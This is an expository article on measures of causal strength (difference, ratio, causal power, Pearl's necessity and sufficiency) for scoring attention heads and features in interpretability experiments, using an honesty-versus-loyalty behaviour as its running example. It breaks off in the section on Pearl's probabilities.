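# Measures of causal strength for scoring neural network components

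## What is scored: components, interventions and behaviours

A measure of causal strength quantifies how much a cause contributes to an effect. Philosophers, statisticians and economists devised the best-known measures for questions such as how far smoking causes lung cancer, or how partners should divide a joint profit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals, have since applied the same measures to parts of networks. They switch a part off, or copy its activity from one run into another, and record how the output changes. Different measures can give quite different scores for the same recordings.

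A *component* is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on by itself. Examples are single neurons, convolutional filters (which detect patterns in an image network), attention heads (which move information between words in a language model) and learned features (directions in the network's activity found by a separate training procedure). The *behaviour* is the output the experimenter wants to explain.

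### A causal model that can be rerun

Researchers usually justify causal claims about a computer program by treating it as a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has variables that the outside world sets, variables that the model computes, and a function for each computed variable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe a language model this way, with the prompt as the outside variable, the activations in each layer as the computed variables, and the layers as the functions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. They add that this is a claim about the program and leaves open whether a network learns anything about causes in the world.

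*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a small example with an input X, two hidden layers H1 = f1(X) and H2 = f2(H1), and an output Y = f3(H2). If one number in H2 is set to zero, H1 stays the same because it is upstream, and f3 computes Y from the altered H2. The input and the intervention fully determine the output scores, so randomness comes only from sampling inputs or interventions.

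Causal effects are much easier to measure in a neural network than in a patient. A doctor can see how a treated patient fares, but not how the same patient would have fared without the treatment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they work around it by comparing groups. The problem can also arise in machine learning when the cause of interest is a training setting, as in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022), because testing each new value means training another network. An experimenter studying a component of an existing network, such as an attention head, avoids the problem by running the same prompt twice, once with the component working and once without. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where researchers cannot measure and set every small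 part exactly.

Geiger and colleagues also point out that, in a sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they have every weight. But nobody can understand the facts in that form, so a causal-strength score compresses them into a usable one. There is more than one reasonable way to compress them.

### The behaviour, as an event and as a margin

The running example is a behaviour in which a language model, asked to choose, answers that honesty matters more than loyalty. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas, some of which set truth against loyalty. In one, a woman who discovers that her brother has been cheating on his wife must choose between urging him to confess and keeping his secret. The models chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time on average. That figure covers only the eleven models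 with the most consistent answers, and only dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer under four wordings, so it overstates how uniform the behaviour is. The models are also old. Still, the preference is strong and simple to test for.

To score a behaviour such as honesty as a yes/no event, the model must commit to an answer. The prompt in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) therefore demands a binding choice between option A and option B and forbids compromise. Someone must also decide which option counts as honest, and these labels can be wrong. When reviewers checked the dataset for *Geometry of Values* (2026), which codes answers in this way, they found options that did not fit their assigned value and pairs with the labels reversed. The order of the options also matters a little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the steadiest of the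 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, kept its choice in 96.1% of cases when they swapped the two options. The event should therefore be "the model picks the honest option" rather than "the model answers A", and the order of the options should be varied.

The event is narrower than honesty. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) defines honesty as being truthful, calibrated and transparent about uncertainty, which applies to everything a model outputs. A model could recommend confession in every dilemma and still get facts wrong in other replies.

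A behaviour either occurs or does not on a single prompt, so its probability is measured over a set of prompts. If the model picks the honest option on 900 of 1,000 dilemmas, the probability of that behaviour is 0.9. By a standard bound that Asiaee applies to such experiments, 738 independently drawn prompts are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, if the experimenter fixes the number in advance.

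A component's score depends on the choice of prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model by the network and the distribution of prompts together. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes a vignette about covering for a friend's mistake at work. A head might matter a great deal on dilemmas like that one and hardly at all on dilemmas about family secrets, so it has no single strength until someone specifies which dilemmas count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) draws a related distinction between general causation, as in "Smoking causes lung cancer", and actual causation, which concerns a single case, as in "Jill's smoking caused her lung cancer". A score over a thousand dilemmas is a general claim, and it may be false of the particular dilemma that someone cares about.

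Scoring a behaviour as a yes/no event discards information. Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it might output next. The *logit difference* here is the logit of the honest option minus the logit of the loyal one, so it is positive when the honest option leads. If only those two answers are in play, a difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of the honest answer, 2 to about 88%, and 4 to about 98%. Measured by probability, a head that always adds 2 to the logit difference therefore looks much more important when the model starts at 50% than when it starts at 88%. Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than probabilities. They are more wary still of yes/no metrics, which can give all the credit to whichever component happens to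 push the total over the threshold.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) gives an example of a continuous metric, from a model making decisions about pain and pleasure. The margin between two answer options was 1.25. Ablating one attention head raised it by 0.063, ablating all sixteen heads in the layer lowered it by 0.063, and ablating any one of three other heads left it unchanged. These shifts are too small to change the model's answer, so a yes/no metric would have missed them, but they may also be too small to matter.

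### Ablation and restoration

*Ablation* starts from a normal run. The experimenter runs the model on a dilemma and notes the answer, then runs it again on the same dilemma. This time, when the computation reaches the chosen head, a baseline value overwrites the head's output, and the later layers carry on from there. If the honest answer disappears, the head was necessary for it, at least on that prompt and with that baseline. Three baselines are common:

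- Zero ablation writes zeros in place of the component's output.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component produced on some other input.

The choice of replacement activation can change which components score highest, and papers do not always name it accurately. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) describes "zeroing out" filters in image networks, but it fixes each filter at its mean output, so later layers still receive a signal with the usual average. Resampling adds noise. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement activations from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between prompts.

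*Restoration* works in the opposite direction. It needs a second prompt, on which the model picks loyalty. One way to get it is to put a sentence before the dilemma stating that truth matters more than loyalty, and to swap the two nouns in the second version. The literature calls the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The experimenter then

1. runs the clean prompt and saves the activations,
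2. runs the corrupted prompt, overwriting the chosen head's output with the saved value,
3. lets the later layers finish and checks whether the honest answer has come back.

*Activation patching* overwrites activations in one run with activations from another. *Denoising* copies them from the clean run into the corrupted one, as above, and *noising* copies them from the corrupted run into the clean one. Noising amounts to resample ablation with a deliberately chosen source. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the component is necessary to maintain it. They warn that neither result implies the other.

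They also warn that patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. The pair above differs in one sentence, so patching will find heads that carry the stated preference but miss heads that process the brother's affair the same way in both prompts. Explaining the model's unprompted leaning towards honesty requires a different pair, perhaps two similar dilemmas on which the model's answers differ.

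With a logit difference, researchers usually report restoration as a fraction. In the form that Asiaee gives, it is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

cut off below 0 and above 1. Suppose that the logit difference is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 1 on the patched run. Recovery is then 2/4, or one half. This number has a known weakness. A patch that merely damages the model, leaving it indifferent between the options, moves the difference from −1 to 0 and earns a recovery of one quarter without carrying anything about honesty. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately to catch such cases.

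### p1, p0 and v(S)

Most of the measures below use only a few quantities. *p1* is the probability of the behaviour when the component is "on", and *p0* is the probability when it is "off". In an ablation experiment, "on" means that the head works as usual and "off" means that the baseline replaces its output. In an invented example with 100 dilemmas, the model chooses honesty in 90 when the head is on and in 60 when it is off, so *p1* = 0.9 and *p0* = 0.6.

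Each dilemma goes through the network both with the head on and with it off, so the two answers can be compared dilemma by dilemma. Some measures need this comparison, whereas a clinical trial would give only the two totals. The results behind the 90 and the 60 might be 58 dilemmas with the honest answer in both runs, 32 with it only when the head is on, 2 with it only when the head is off, and 8 with it in neither run.

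Components also act together. The coalition value, *v(S)*, is how often, or how strongly, the behaviour appears when the experimenter ablates every component outside the set S. A toy model with two heads, A and B, has four sets to try.

| Heads left intact | v(S): probability of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

This table includes the p1 and p0 from the example above. For head A, with B left alone, p1 is in the last row and p0 is in the row for B only. The number of rows doubles with each added component, and Ghorbani and Zou scored 17,216 filters in one image network, so in practice researchers have to sample v(S) instead of tabulating it.

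Leaving a component intact is different from restoring it, and can give it a different score. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron in a corrupted run brings back "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output, so the neuron gets a full score. If the head is ablated and only the neuron is left intact, the neuron's input lacks "Nobel", so the completion fails and the neuron scores zero.

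### Scores, rankings and shares

A *score* is any number attached to a component. A *ranking* keeps only the order of the scores. *Shares* are portions of a fixed total and add up to it. People easily mistake scores for shares, as in "this head accounts for 75% of the behaviour", but most scores can't be interpreted that way.

In the table, the two heads together raise the honest answer from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Ablating only A lowers it by 0.3 and ablating only B lowers it by 0.2, which add up to 0.5. Keeping only A intact raises it by 0.2 over having neither, and keeping only B intact raises it by 0.1, which add up to 0.3. Both pairs of scores rank A first, but neither adds up to 0.4. Reading the ablation drops as shares of the total would credit A with 75% of the effect and B with 50%.

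A ranking can still be useful. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ranked attention heads by how well a simple classifier could tell truthful from false answers using each head's activity. Suppressing the top 15% of heads in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reduced its rate of truthful answers, as graded by another model, from 0.61 to 0.14. Suppressing the same number of random heads also caused a considerable drop, to 0.41, but the ranking had clearly found heads that matter more than average. It doesn't show how much of the effect is due to each head, because the classifier measures what information is present in a head, which the model may not use, and the ablation yields one number for the whole group.

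Different scoring methods can also rank the same components very differently. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) scored the components of two reward models, which grade answers during the training of language models, using both patching and a linear breakdown of the grade into each component's direct contribution. The mean rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. The linear breakdown involves no intervention, so it is not a causal measure. But measures based on interventions, which come in three families, can also disagree with one another.

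The probabilistic family is based on the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect, and it scores a component by comparing p1 with p0. It goes back to I. J. Good in the 1960s, Patrick Suppes in 1970 and Ellery Eells in 1991. Pearl's family measures the probability that the behaviour would have vanished without the component, or would have appeared with it. The third family is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, which Ghorbani and Zou applied to neurons in 2020. It is the only one of the three designed to produce shares.

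## First view: causal strength is how much a component raises the probability of the behaviour

Smoking causes lung cancer, even though many smokers never develop it. Probabilistic theories of causation allow for this by requiring only that a cause make its effect more likely. David Hume's older view was that an effect always follows its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one problem with Hume's view using salt that a sorcerer has hexed. Hexed salt always dissolves in water, but so does ordinary salt, so the hex doesn't cause it to dissolve. An attention head can be like the hex. If a model picks the honest option on 90% of dilemmas whether the head is on or off, the head doesn't affect how often the model is honest, even though the model usually answers honestly when the head is on.

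A score for the head therefore has to compare p1 with p0, which can be done in many ways. Fitelson and Hitchcock surveyed the proposals in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (2011). Sprenger considered seven of them in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2017) and argued for the difference, p1 − p0. In the table, *c* is how often the component is on, and *p* is the overall rate of the behaviour, which equals c × p1 + (1 − c) × p0.

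| Measure | Formula | Score if the component changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl-Halpern | p1 | p1 |
| Suppes | p1 − p | 0 |
| Eells (difference measure) | p1 − p0 | 0 |
| Galton | 4c(1 − c)(p1 − p0) | 0 |
| Lewis (ratio measure) | p1 / p0 | 1 |
| Cheng (causal power) | (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) | 0 |
| Good | log[(1 − p0) / (1 − p1)] | 0 |

The network's weights alone don't give a usable causal strength score for an attention head, because each weight describes one connection and the head affects the answer through many. *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* does mention the "synaptic weights" of connectionist networks as natural candidates for causal strengths.

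The probabilities in these formulas must come from interventions. Ice cream sales and swimming pool visits rise together because both depend on the weather. Sprenger points out that if the pool is closed for renovation, you can no longer infer anything about ice cream sales from the lack of visitors. Similarly, a network feature that fires on prompts about family might accompany loyal answers without producing any of them. It would look like a cause if you compared the prompts on which it fires with the rest, but not if you clamped it on and then off over the same prompts.

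Two of the seven formulas are really one measure on two scales. Sprenger calls measures *ordinally equivalent* if they put every set of cause-effect pairs in the same order. Cheng's and Good's are an example, because

causal power = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = 1 − e^(−Good's measure).

Good's measure and causal power always rank components in the same order, but their scales are quite different. If p1 is 0.9 and p0 is 0.6, Good's measure is log 4, or about 1.39, and causal power is 0.75. Causal power can't exceed 1, whereas Good's measure grows without limit as p1 approaches 1. A component can therefore be twice as strong as another on one scale but not on the other.

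### Three features and three winners

The remaining measures can disagree about the order as well. Suppose that an experimenter has three learned features, X, Y and Z, and clamps each of them on and then off over a set of dilemmas, with these invented results:

| Feature | p1 | p0 | Difference | Ratio | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.5 | **0.75** |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | **8** | 0.37 |
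| Z | 0.70 | 0.30 | **0.40** | 2.33 | 0.57 |

Each measure ranks a different feature first. The difference gives the order Z, Y, X; the ratio gives Y, Z, X; and causal power gives X, Z, Y.

Z comes first on the difference because switching it on adds the most honest answers, 40 per 100 dilemmas. Y adds only 35, but it makes honest answers eight times as common because the model is hardly ever honest without it. X adds the fewest, 30, but the model wasn't honest on only 40 dilemmas per 100 without it, so X removes three quarters of those failures.

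Comolatti and Hoel's *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (2022) helps explain the disagreement. They treat p1 as the sufficiency of a cause and 1 − p0 as its necessity, and rewrite more than a dozen measures in terms of these two quantities or generalisations of them. The difference is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Causal power divides this by necessity, and a rescaled version of the ratio, (p1 − p0)/p1, divides it by sufficiency. X has a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.4, Y has 0.4 and 0.95, and Z has 0.7 for both, so dividing by necessity raises X's score the most and dividing by sufficiency raises Y's the most. Comolatti and Hoel emphasise how similarly the measures behave, and most of them rise and fall together as noise is added in their simulations, but the three measures here still rank X, Y and Z in three different orders.

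(Judea Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are different quantities with confusingly similar names, although under certain assumptions they reduce to these same formulas.)

Causal power has a derivation behind it that the other two lack. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed it as an account of how people judge causes, and Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, showed that her model is a "noisy or" gate. In such a gate, each cause that is present either succeeds or fails in producing the effect, independently of the others, and the effect occurs if at least one succeeds. Let q be the probability that X succeeds. With X on, the behaviour is absent only if X fails and everything else fails too:

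1 − p1 = (1 − p0)(1 − q).

Solving for q gives Cheng's formula, so causal power estimates how often X would produce the behaviour if nothing else were producing it. For the numbers above, 0.1 = 0.4 × (1 − q), so q is 0.75. The estimate depends on the assumptions. Glymour notes that if an unobserved factor tends to stop X from working, nobody can recover X's power from these data, even by intervening on X.

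Changing which answer is counted also affects the measures differently. In a forced choice between honesty and loyalty, a feature that makes honest answers more common makes loyal ones less common by the same amount, so the difference only changes sign. The ratio changes much more. X multiplies the probability of an honest answer by 1.5, but switching it off multiplies the probability of a loyal answer by 4, from 0.1 to 0.4. For Z and Y, the loyal-answer ratios are 2.33 and 1.58. Ranking features by how much they reduce loyal answers therefore gives X, Z, Y. This matches the causal power ranking because Good's measure is the logarithm of this ratio. Anyone who reports a ratio should say which answer they counted and why.

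Relabelling can have a large effect with real data. Suppes's *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* gives cholera figures for 818 people. Of the 279 who were inoculated, 276 escaped the disease, as did 473 of the 539 who were not. The escape rate was 98.9% with inoculation and 87.8% without, a ratio of only 1.13. Inoculation looks much more effective if you count cases, which were about 11 times as common without it. The difference is 0.11 and causal power is 0.91. For a vaccine, people usually want the causal power, which here means that inoculation prevented 91% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred (assuming that the two groups were alike in other respects).

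Sampling error is another reason the choice of measure matters. Suppose the estimates of p1 and p0 for Y could each be wrong by up to 0.05. The true difference then lies between 0.25 and 0.45, but the true ratio could be anything above 3.5, because p0 might be zero. Causal power has the same problem when the behaviour almost always occurs with the component off. If a ranking by ratio puts very rare behaviours at the top, their positions may mostly reflect noise.

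### When the rankings have to agree

X, Y and Z differ in both p1 and p0. In the most common experiments on networks, the components all have the same p1 or all have the same p0, so most of the differences between the measures' rankings disappear.

Take ablation first. If the experimenter uses one set of prompts, "on" is the same intact network for every component, so they all share p1 and only p0 varies. Now

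- the difference, p1 − p0, falls as p0 rises,
- the ratio, p1/p0, falls as p0 rises,
- causal power, 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), also falls as p0 rises, as long as p1 is below 1.

All three measures rank the components by p0 alone, so the component whose removal leaves the fewest honest answers comes first. The exception is causal power when the intact network shows the behaviour on every prompt. Then p1 is 1, and causal power is 1 for every component whose removal makes any difference, so those components tie. This could easily happen in practice, because researchers often select prompts on which the model already behaves as they want. The Pearl-Halpern measure does even worse, because it consists of p1 alone and so ties every component in every ablation experiment of this kind.

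With restoration, "off" is the same corrupted run for every component, so all components share p0 and only p1 varies. The difference, the ratio and causal power all increase with p1, so they again rank the components in the same order as p1 itself. The ratio is undefined if the corrupted run never shows the behaviour, because p0 is then zero.

The three measures rank the components in the same order but give different answers about how much stronger one is than another. Suppose that p1 is 0.9, and that ablating one head lowers the probability of the behaviour to 0.6 while ablating another lowers it to 0.3. The second head is twice as strong by the difference (0.6 against 0.3) and by the ratio (3 against 1.5), but only slightly stronger by causal power (0.86 against 0.75). Any of the three is suitable for choosing which ten heads to study next, but a researcher who wants to claim that one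 head matters twice as much as another has to choose a formula and defend it.

The full disagreement returns when the components share neither probability. This happens when researchers clamp features to a high value and then to zero, as with X, Y and Z, because neither setting is the network's normal state. It also happens when they compare heads from different models, heads tested on different prompts, or the effects of one head on several behaviours. In a plain ablation study, however, I-versus-J arguments about the right formula are irrelevant. The choice between ablating and restoring matters more, because the two experiments vary different probabilities and so may rank components differently.

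### How often the component is on

Suppes's measure and Galton's also depend on how often the cause occurs, c. Suppes subtracts the overall rate of the effect from its rate given the cause. In the cholera data, he compares the 98.9% of inoculated people who escaped the disease with the 91.6% of all 818 people who did, a rise of 0.07. The overall rate includes the inoculated, so the rise shrinks as more people are inoculated. Suppes's measure equals (1 − c)(p1 − p0), so it would be zero if everybody were inoculated.

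Sprenger considers this unacceptable in a measure of causal strength. He imagines a drug trial with 100 people in the treatment group and 50 in the control group, where Suppes's measure can be at most 1/3. If the group sizes are swapped, the maximum becomes 2/3, even though the drug is the same and only an administrative decision has changed.

Comolatti and Hoel show that Galton's measure comes from the covariance between cause and effect, which measures how far the two vary together (their version omits the factor 4). A component that is always on or always off therefore scores zero, because it doesn't vary. Comolatti and Hoel object to using the frequencies that happen to occur in the world, because a light switch's power over the bulb would then depend on how often the people in the house used it. *Pearson's Wrong Turning* (2022) argues more broadly that Karl Pearson, who pioneered measures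 of this type, deliberately made them measures of association, and that researchers now routinely use them to measure causation, for which they were never suited.

The two measures treat rare features in opposite ways. Here are their scores for a feature with a difference of 0.40:

| How often the feature is on | Suppes | Galton |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts | 0.396 | 0.016 |
| 50% of prompts | 0.200 | 0.400 |
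| 99% of prompts | 0.004 | 0.016 |

An attention head is always on in a working network, so both measures give it zero if they use its natural frequency. An experimenter can switch it off in half of the runs, but then the score partly reflects that choice. The measures suit learned features better, because these fire on only some prompts. A feature that fires on 1% of prompts can't account for much of the variation in honesty across a particular dataset, so Galton's low score is sensible as a measure of that contribution. It is misleading as a measure of what would happen if the feature were switched on.

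### Averaging over background contexts

So far each component has had one p1 and one p0, but these are averages over prompts, and an average can hide a lot. Ellery Eells dealt with this by splitting the population into *background contexts*. A context fixes every other relevant factor one way or the other, such as "lives in the country, has no asbestos exposure". Kleinberg and Mishra (2012), in *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures*, give his formula for what he called the average degree of causal significance:

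Σ P(K) × [P(E | K, C) − P(E | K, not C)].

This measure of causal strength is the difference that the cause C makes to the effect E within each context K, averaged over contexts according to how common each one is.

Suppose clamping a feature on raises the rate of honest answers from 0.55 to 0.95 in dilemmas about work, and lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60 in dilemmas about family secrets. If 80% of the prompts are about work, the average change is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.30. If only 20% are about work, it is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. A researcher who looked only at the second average would discard the feature, even though it has substantial effects in both kinds of dilemma.

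Eells would call this feature a *mixed cause*. He reserved "positive cause" for something that raises the probability of the effect in every context. John Dupré objected with the example of a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers against lung cancer. By Eells's definition, smoking would then no longer be a positive cause of cancer in the population as a whole, but we would still say that smoking causes cancer. Dupré proposed using the weighted average of the effect across contexts instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a dispute over how to use the word "cause", since both sides agree about whom smoking harms and whom it protects. I think the same is true for networks, so a paper should report the effect for each kind of prompt alongside the average.

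The other components of the network are background factors too. In the two-head model from the previous section, head A adds 0.3 to the rate of honest answers when head B is intact and 0.2 when B is off. An ordinary ablation experiment leaves B intact, so it measures only the 0.3. Eells's formula also gives the 0.3 all the weight, because it weights contexts by how common they are, and B is never off in normal use.

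But holding fixed a factor through which a cause acts can hide the cause's effect. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. Among people with equal amounts of tar, smokers would be no more likely to get cancer than non-smokers, so holding tar fixed would make smoking look harmless. For the same reason, an experimenter who wants to measure a head's whole effect should let the later layers respond to its removal and hold fixed only the components that the head can't influence.

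### Sprenger's case for the difference

Sprenger starts from a weak requirement. Causal strength should depend on the probability of the effect under the cause and its probability under some alternative, and it should never fall when the first probability rises or rise when the second does. He then adds conditions and proves which measures satisfy them. Someone who rejects his conditions can still use the theorems to find which measure fits the conditions they prefer.

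One condition is *Separability of Effects*. Sprenger's example is a teacher who sets more assignments, after which students can pass with honours, pass normally or fail. The assignments should have a larger effect on passing at all than on passing with honours only if they also make normal passes more likely. If they leave the probability of a normal pass unchanged, the two effects should be equal. This condition is enough to make the score depend only on the difference p1 − p0, because adding an unaffected outcome raises p1 and p0 by the same amount and must leave the score unchanged.

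The condition suits language models well, because a model can express one answer in many mutually exclusive ways. Suppose a head raises the rate of "confess everything" from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves "confess in part" at 0.2. If both count as honest, the head raises the rate of honest answers from 0.5 to 0.7. The difference is 0.2 whether or not partial confessions are included, but including them lowers the ratio from 1.67 to 1.4 and raises causal power from 0.29 to 0.40, even though the head doesn't affect them.

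*Multiplicativity* requires that, if C affects E only through X, the strength of C for E equals the strength of C for X times the strength of X for E. A chain is then no stronger than its weakest link, and a link of strength 1 leaves the chain's strength unchanged. Sprenger concedes that other operations might meet these conditions, but multiplication is the simplest, and it matches how coefficients combine in linear models. Suppose that a head turns on a later neuron 90% of the time, against 10% without the head, and that the honest answer has a probability of 0.8 with the neuron on and 0.3 with it off. The differences in probability for the two links are 0.8 and 0.5, with a product of 0.4. The head raises the probability of the honest answer from 0.35 to 0.75, which is also a difference of 0.4. The probability ratios for the two links multiply to 24, but the ratio for the whole chain is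 only about 2.14.

Neither argument settles the scale. Sprenger proves that any measure satisfying either condition ranks components in the same order as the difference, but the cube of the difference also satisfies both conditions. The proofs therefore support ranking components by the difference, but not the claim that a component with 0.4 is exactly twice as strong as one with 0.2.

Sprenger's remaining argument is against the ratio. Rain in New York increases umbrella sales there and has no influence on whether FC Barcelona win their next Champions League match. Rain should therefore be a weaker cause of "umbrella sales rise and Barcelona win" than of "umbrella sales rise". But adding the unrelated match to the effect multiplies p1 and p0 by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Sprenger proves that only the ratio and its ordinal equivalents have this property, which he calls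 *No Dilution*. He worries that it could mislead doctors, because a painkiller gets the same ratio for "relieves headache and lowers cholesterol" as for "relieves headache", even if it has no effect on cholesterol.

This argument is less decisive for networks than it looks. Suppose that the model fails to give its answer in the required format 20% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the head under study. If only well-formatted honest answers count, p1 drops from 0.9 to 0.72 and p0 from 0.6 to 0.48. The difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24, while the ratio stays at 1.5. That stability might be useful to a researcher comparing results from two laboratories with different formatting rules. The argument also has little force against causal power, which falls from 0.75 to 0.46 in this example. Sprenger's theorem covers a variant that switches to a ratio for preventive causes, and by his own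 classification Cheng's original formula doesn't satisfy No Dilution.

### Parallel paths and added logits

Multiplicativity may not hold in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which all later layers take as input and from which the model computes its answer. A head can therefore affect the answer both directly and through any later component that responds to it. Sprenger's proof assumes that the cause makes no further difference once the state of X is known, and the head's direct effect violates this assumption.

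Take the head and neuron from before, and let the head also add 0.1 to the probability of honesty directly:

| | Neuron on | Neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| Head on | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Head off | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The neuron still comes on 90% of the time with the head on and 10% with it off. The head's total effect is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. The path through the neuron has strength 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which leaves out the head's direct effect of 0.10. The two effects sum to the total only because the neuron makes the same difference whether the head is on or off. Even with a single path, multiplying strengths can give the wrong total if the neuron's exact activation matters and the experimenter records only "on" or "off".

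The figure of 0.50 still correctly describes the effect of switching the head on. Sprenger intends the difference to combine all paths, much as a doctor cares whether a migraine drug works rather than how. But one of the reasons for preferring the difference to its rivals does not apply to this network. Sprenger lists how the measures behave when there is more than one path among the problems that nobody had yet investigated.

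Glymour calculates total causal power over parallel paths by multiplying the powers along each path, then finding the probability that at least one path succeeds. If the direct path has a power of 0.5 and the indirect path has a power of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This rule holds only if every cause promotes the behaviour and the links succeed or fail independently. Some network components make the behaviour less likely, and Glymour describes total power as "tricky" when a cause both promotes and prevents its effect.

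Nor do heads combine like independent causes in a noisy-or gate. Their direct contributions to the answer add up as logits. Here are the three scores for the earlier example of a head that always adds 2 to the logit difference, from three different starting points:

| p0 | p1 | Difference | Ratio | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
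| 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.85 |

The head changes the logit difference by the same amount in every row, yet the ratio is highest in the first row, the probability difference in the second and causal power in the third. A researcher interested in the head's own contribution should report the change in the logit difference, and one interested in how often the model's answers change should report the probability difference.

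Sprenger limits his conclusion to causal strength as difference-making, meaning how the effect would change if someone intervened on the cause. He explicitly leaves open whether the difference is also the right basis for attributing responsibility. A cause can be responsible for an effect but make little difference to it if a backup would have produced the effect anyway. For example, when an assassin poisons a king whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot, p1 is close to 1 but the difference is close to 0.

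## Second view: causal strength is necessity, sufficiency or both

The difference measure describes how often an outcome occurs across a population, but courts usually have to decide what caused the outcome in one person's case. If a factory's chemical raises the local rate of leukaemia, a patient who sues has to show that the chemical probably caused her own leukaemia, which she might have developed anyway. Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for claims about individual cases like hers. Researchers can apply them to a network component, with prompts in place of patients.

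### Pearl's three probabilities

Let Y1 be 1 if the behaviour occurs on a prompt with the component on, and 0 otherwise. Let Y0 be the same with the component off. Then p1 is the probability that Y1 = 1, and p0 is the probability that Y0 = 1. In this notation, the definitions in Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) are as follows.

- The *probability of necessity* is PN = P(Y0 = 0 | on, Y1 = 1). Given that the component was on and the behaviour occurred, this is the probability that it would not have occurred with the component off.
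- The *probability of sufficiency* is PS = P(Y1 = 1 | off, Y0 = 0). Given that the component was off and the behaviour was absent, this is the probability that it would have occurred with the component on.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is PNS = P(Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0). This is the probability that the behaviour occurs with the component on and does not occur with it off.

The patient's lawyer needs PN, because the exposure and the disease have already happened. Tian and Pearl suggest PS for a policy maker who wants to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people. For an attention head, PN applies to cases where the head is working and the model answers honestly, and PS applies to cases where the head is off and the model doesn't answer honestly.

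All three definitions involve both Y1 and Y0 for the same prompt, whereas p1 and p0 each involve only one of them. If a network gives one fixed answer to each prompt in each condition, every prompt is one of four types. On *always* prompts the behaviour occurs whether the component is on or off, and on *never* prompts it occurs in neither case. On *helped* prompts it occurs only with the component on, and on *hurt* prompts only with the component off. PNS is the share of helped prompts.

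Here are two invented heads, each tested on 100 dilemmas:

| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 50 | 40 |
| Helped | 20 | 30 |
| Hurt | 0 | 10 |
| Never honest | 30 | 20 |
| p1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| p0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PNS | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| PN | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PS | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With H1 on, the model is honest on 70 dilemmas, and 20 of those answers depend on the head, so PN is 20/70. With H1 off, the model is not honest on 50 dilemmas, and switching the head on makes it honest on 20 of them, so PS is 20/50. For H2, PN is 30/70 and PS is 30/50.

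Every measure in the previous section gives these heads the same score, because each depends only on p1 and p0 (and, for two of them, on how often the component is on). But H2 changes the answer on 40 dilemmas and H1 on only 20. This difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular honest answer depended on the head. The best argument for Pearl's measures is that they describe what the head did on individual prompts, without letting effects in opposite directions cancel out.

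### What p1 and p0 can establish

A clinical trial gives only p1 and p0. To see how much this reveals about Pearl's probabilities, write the two totals in terms of the four types:

p1 = always + helped
p0 = always + hurt
p1 − p0 = helped − hurt.

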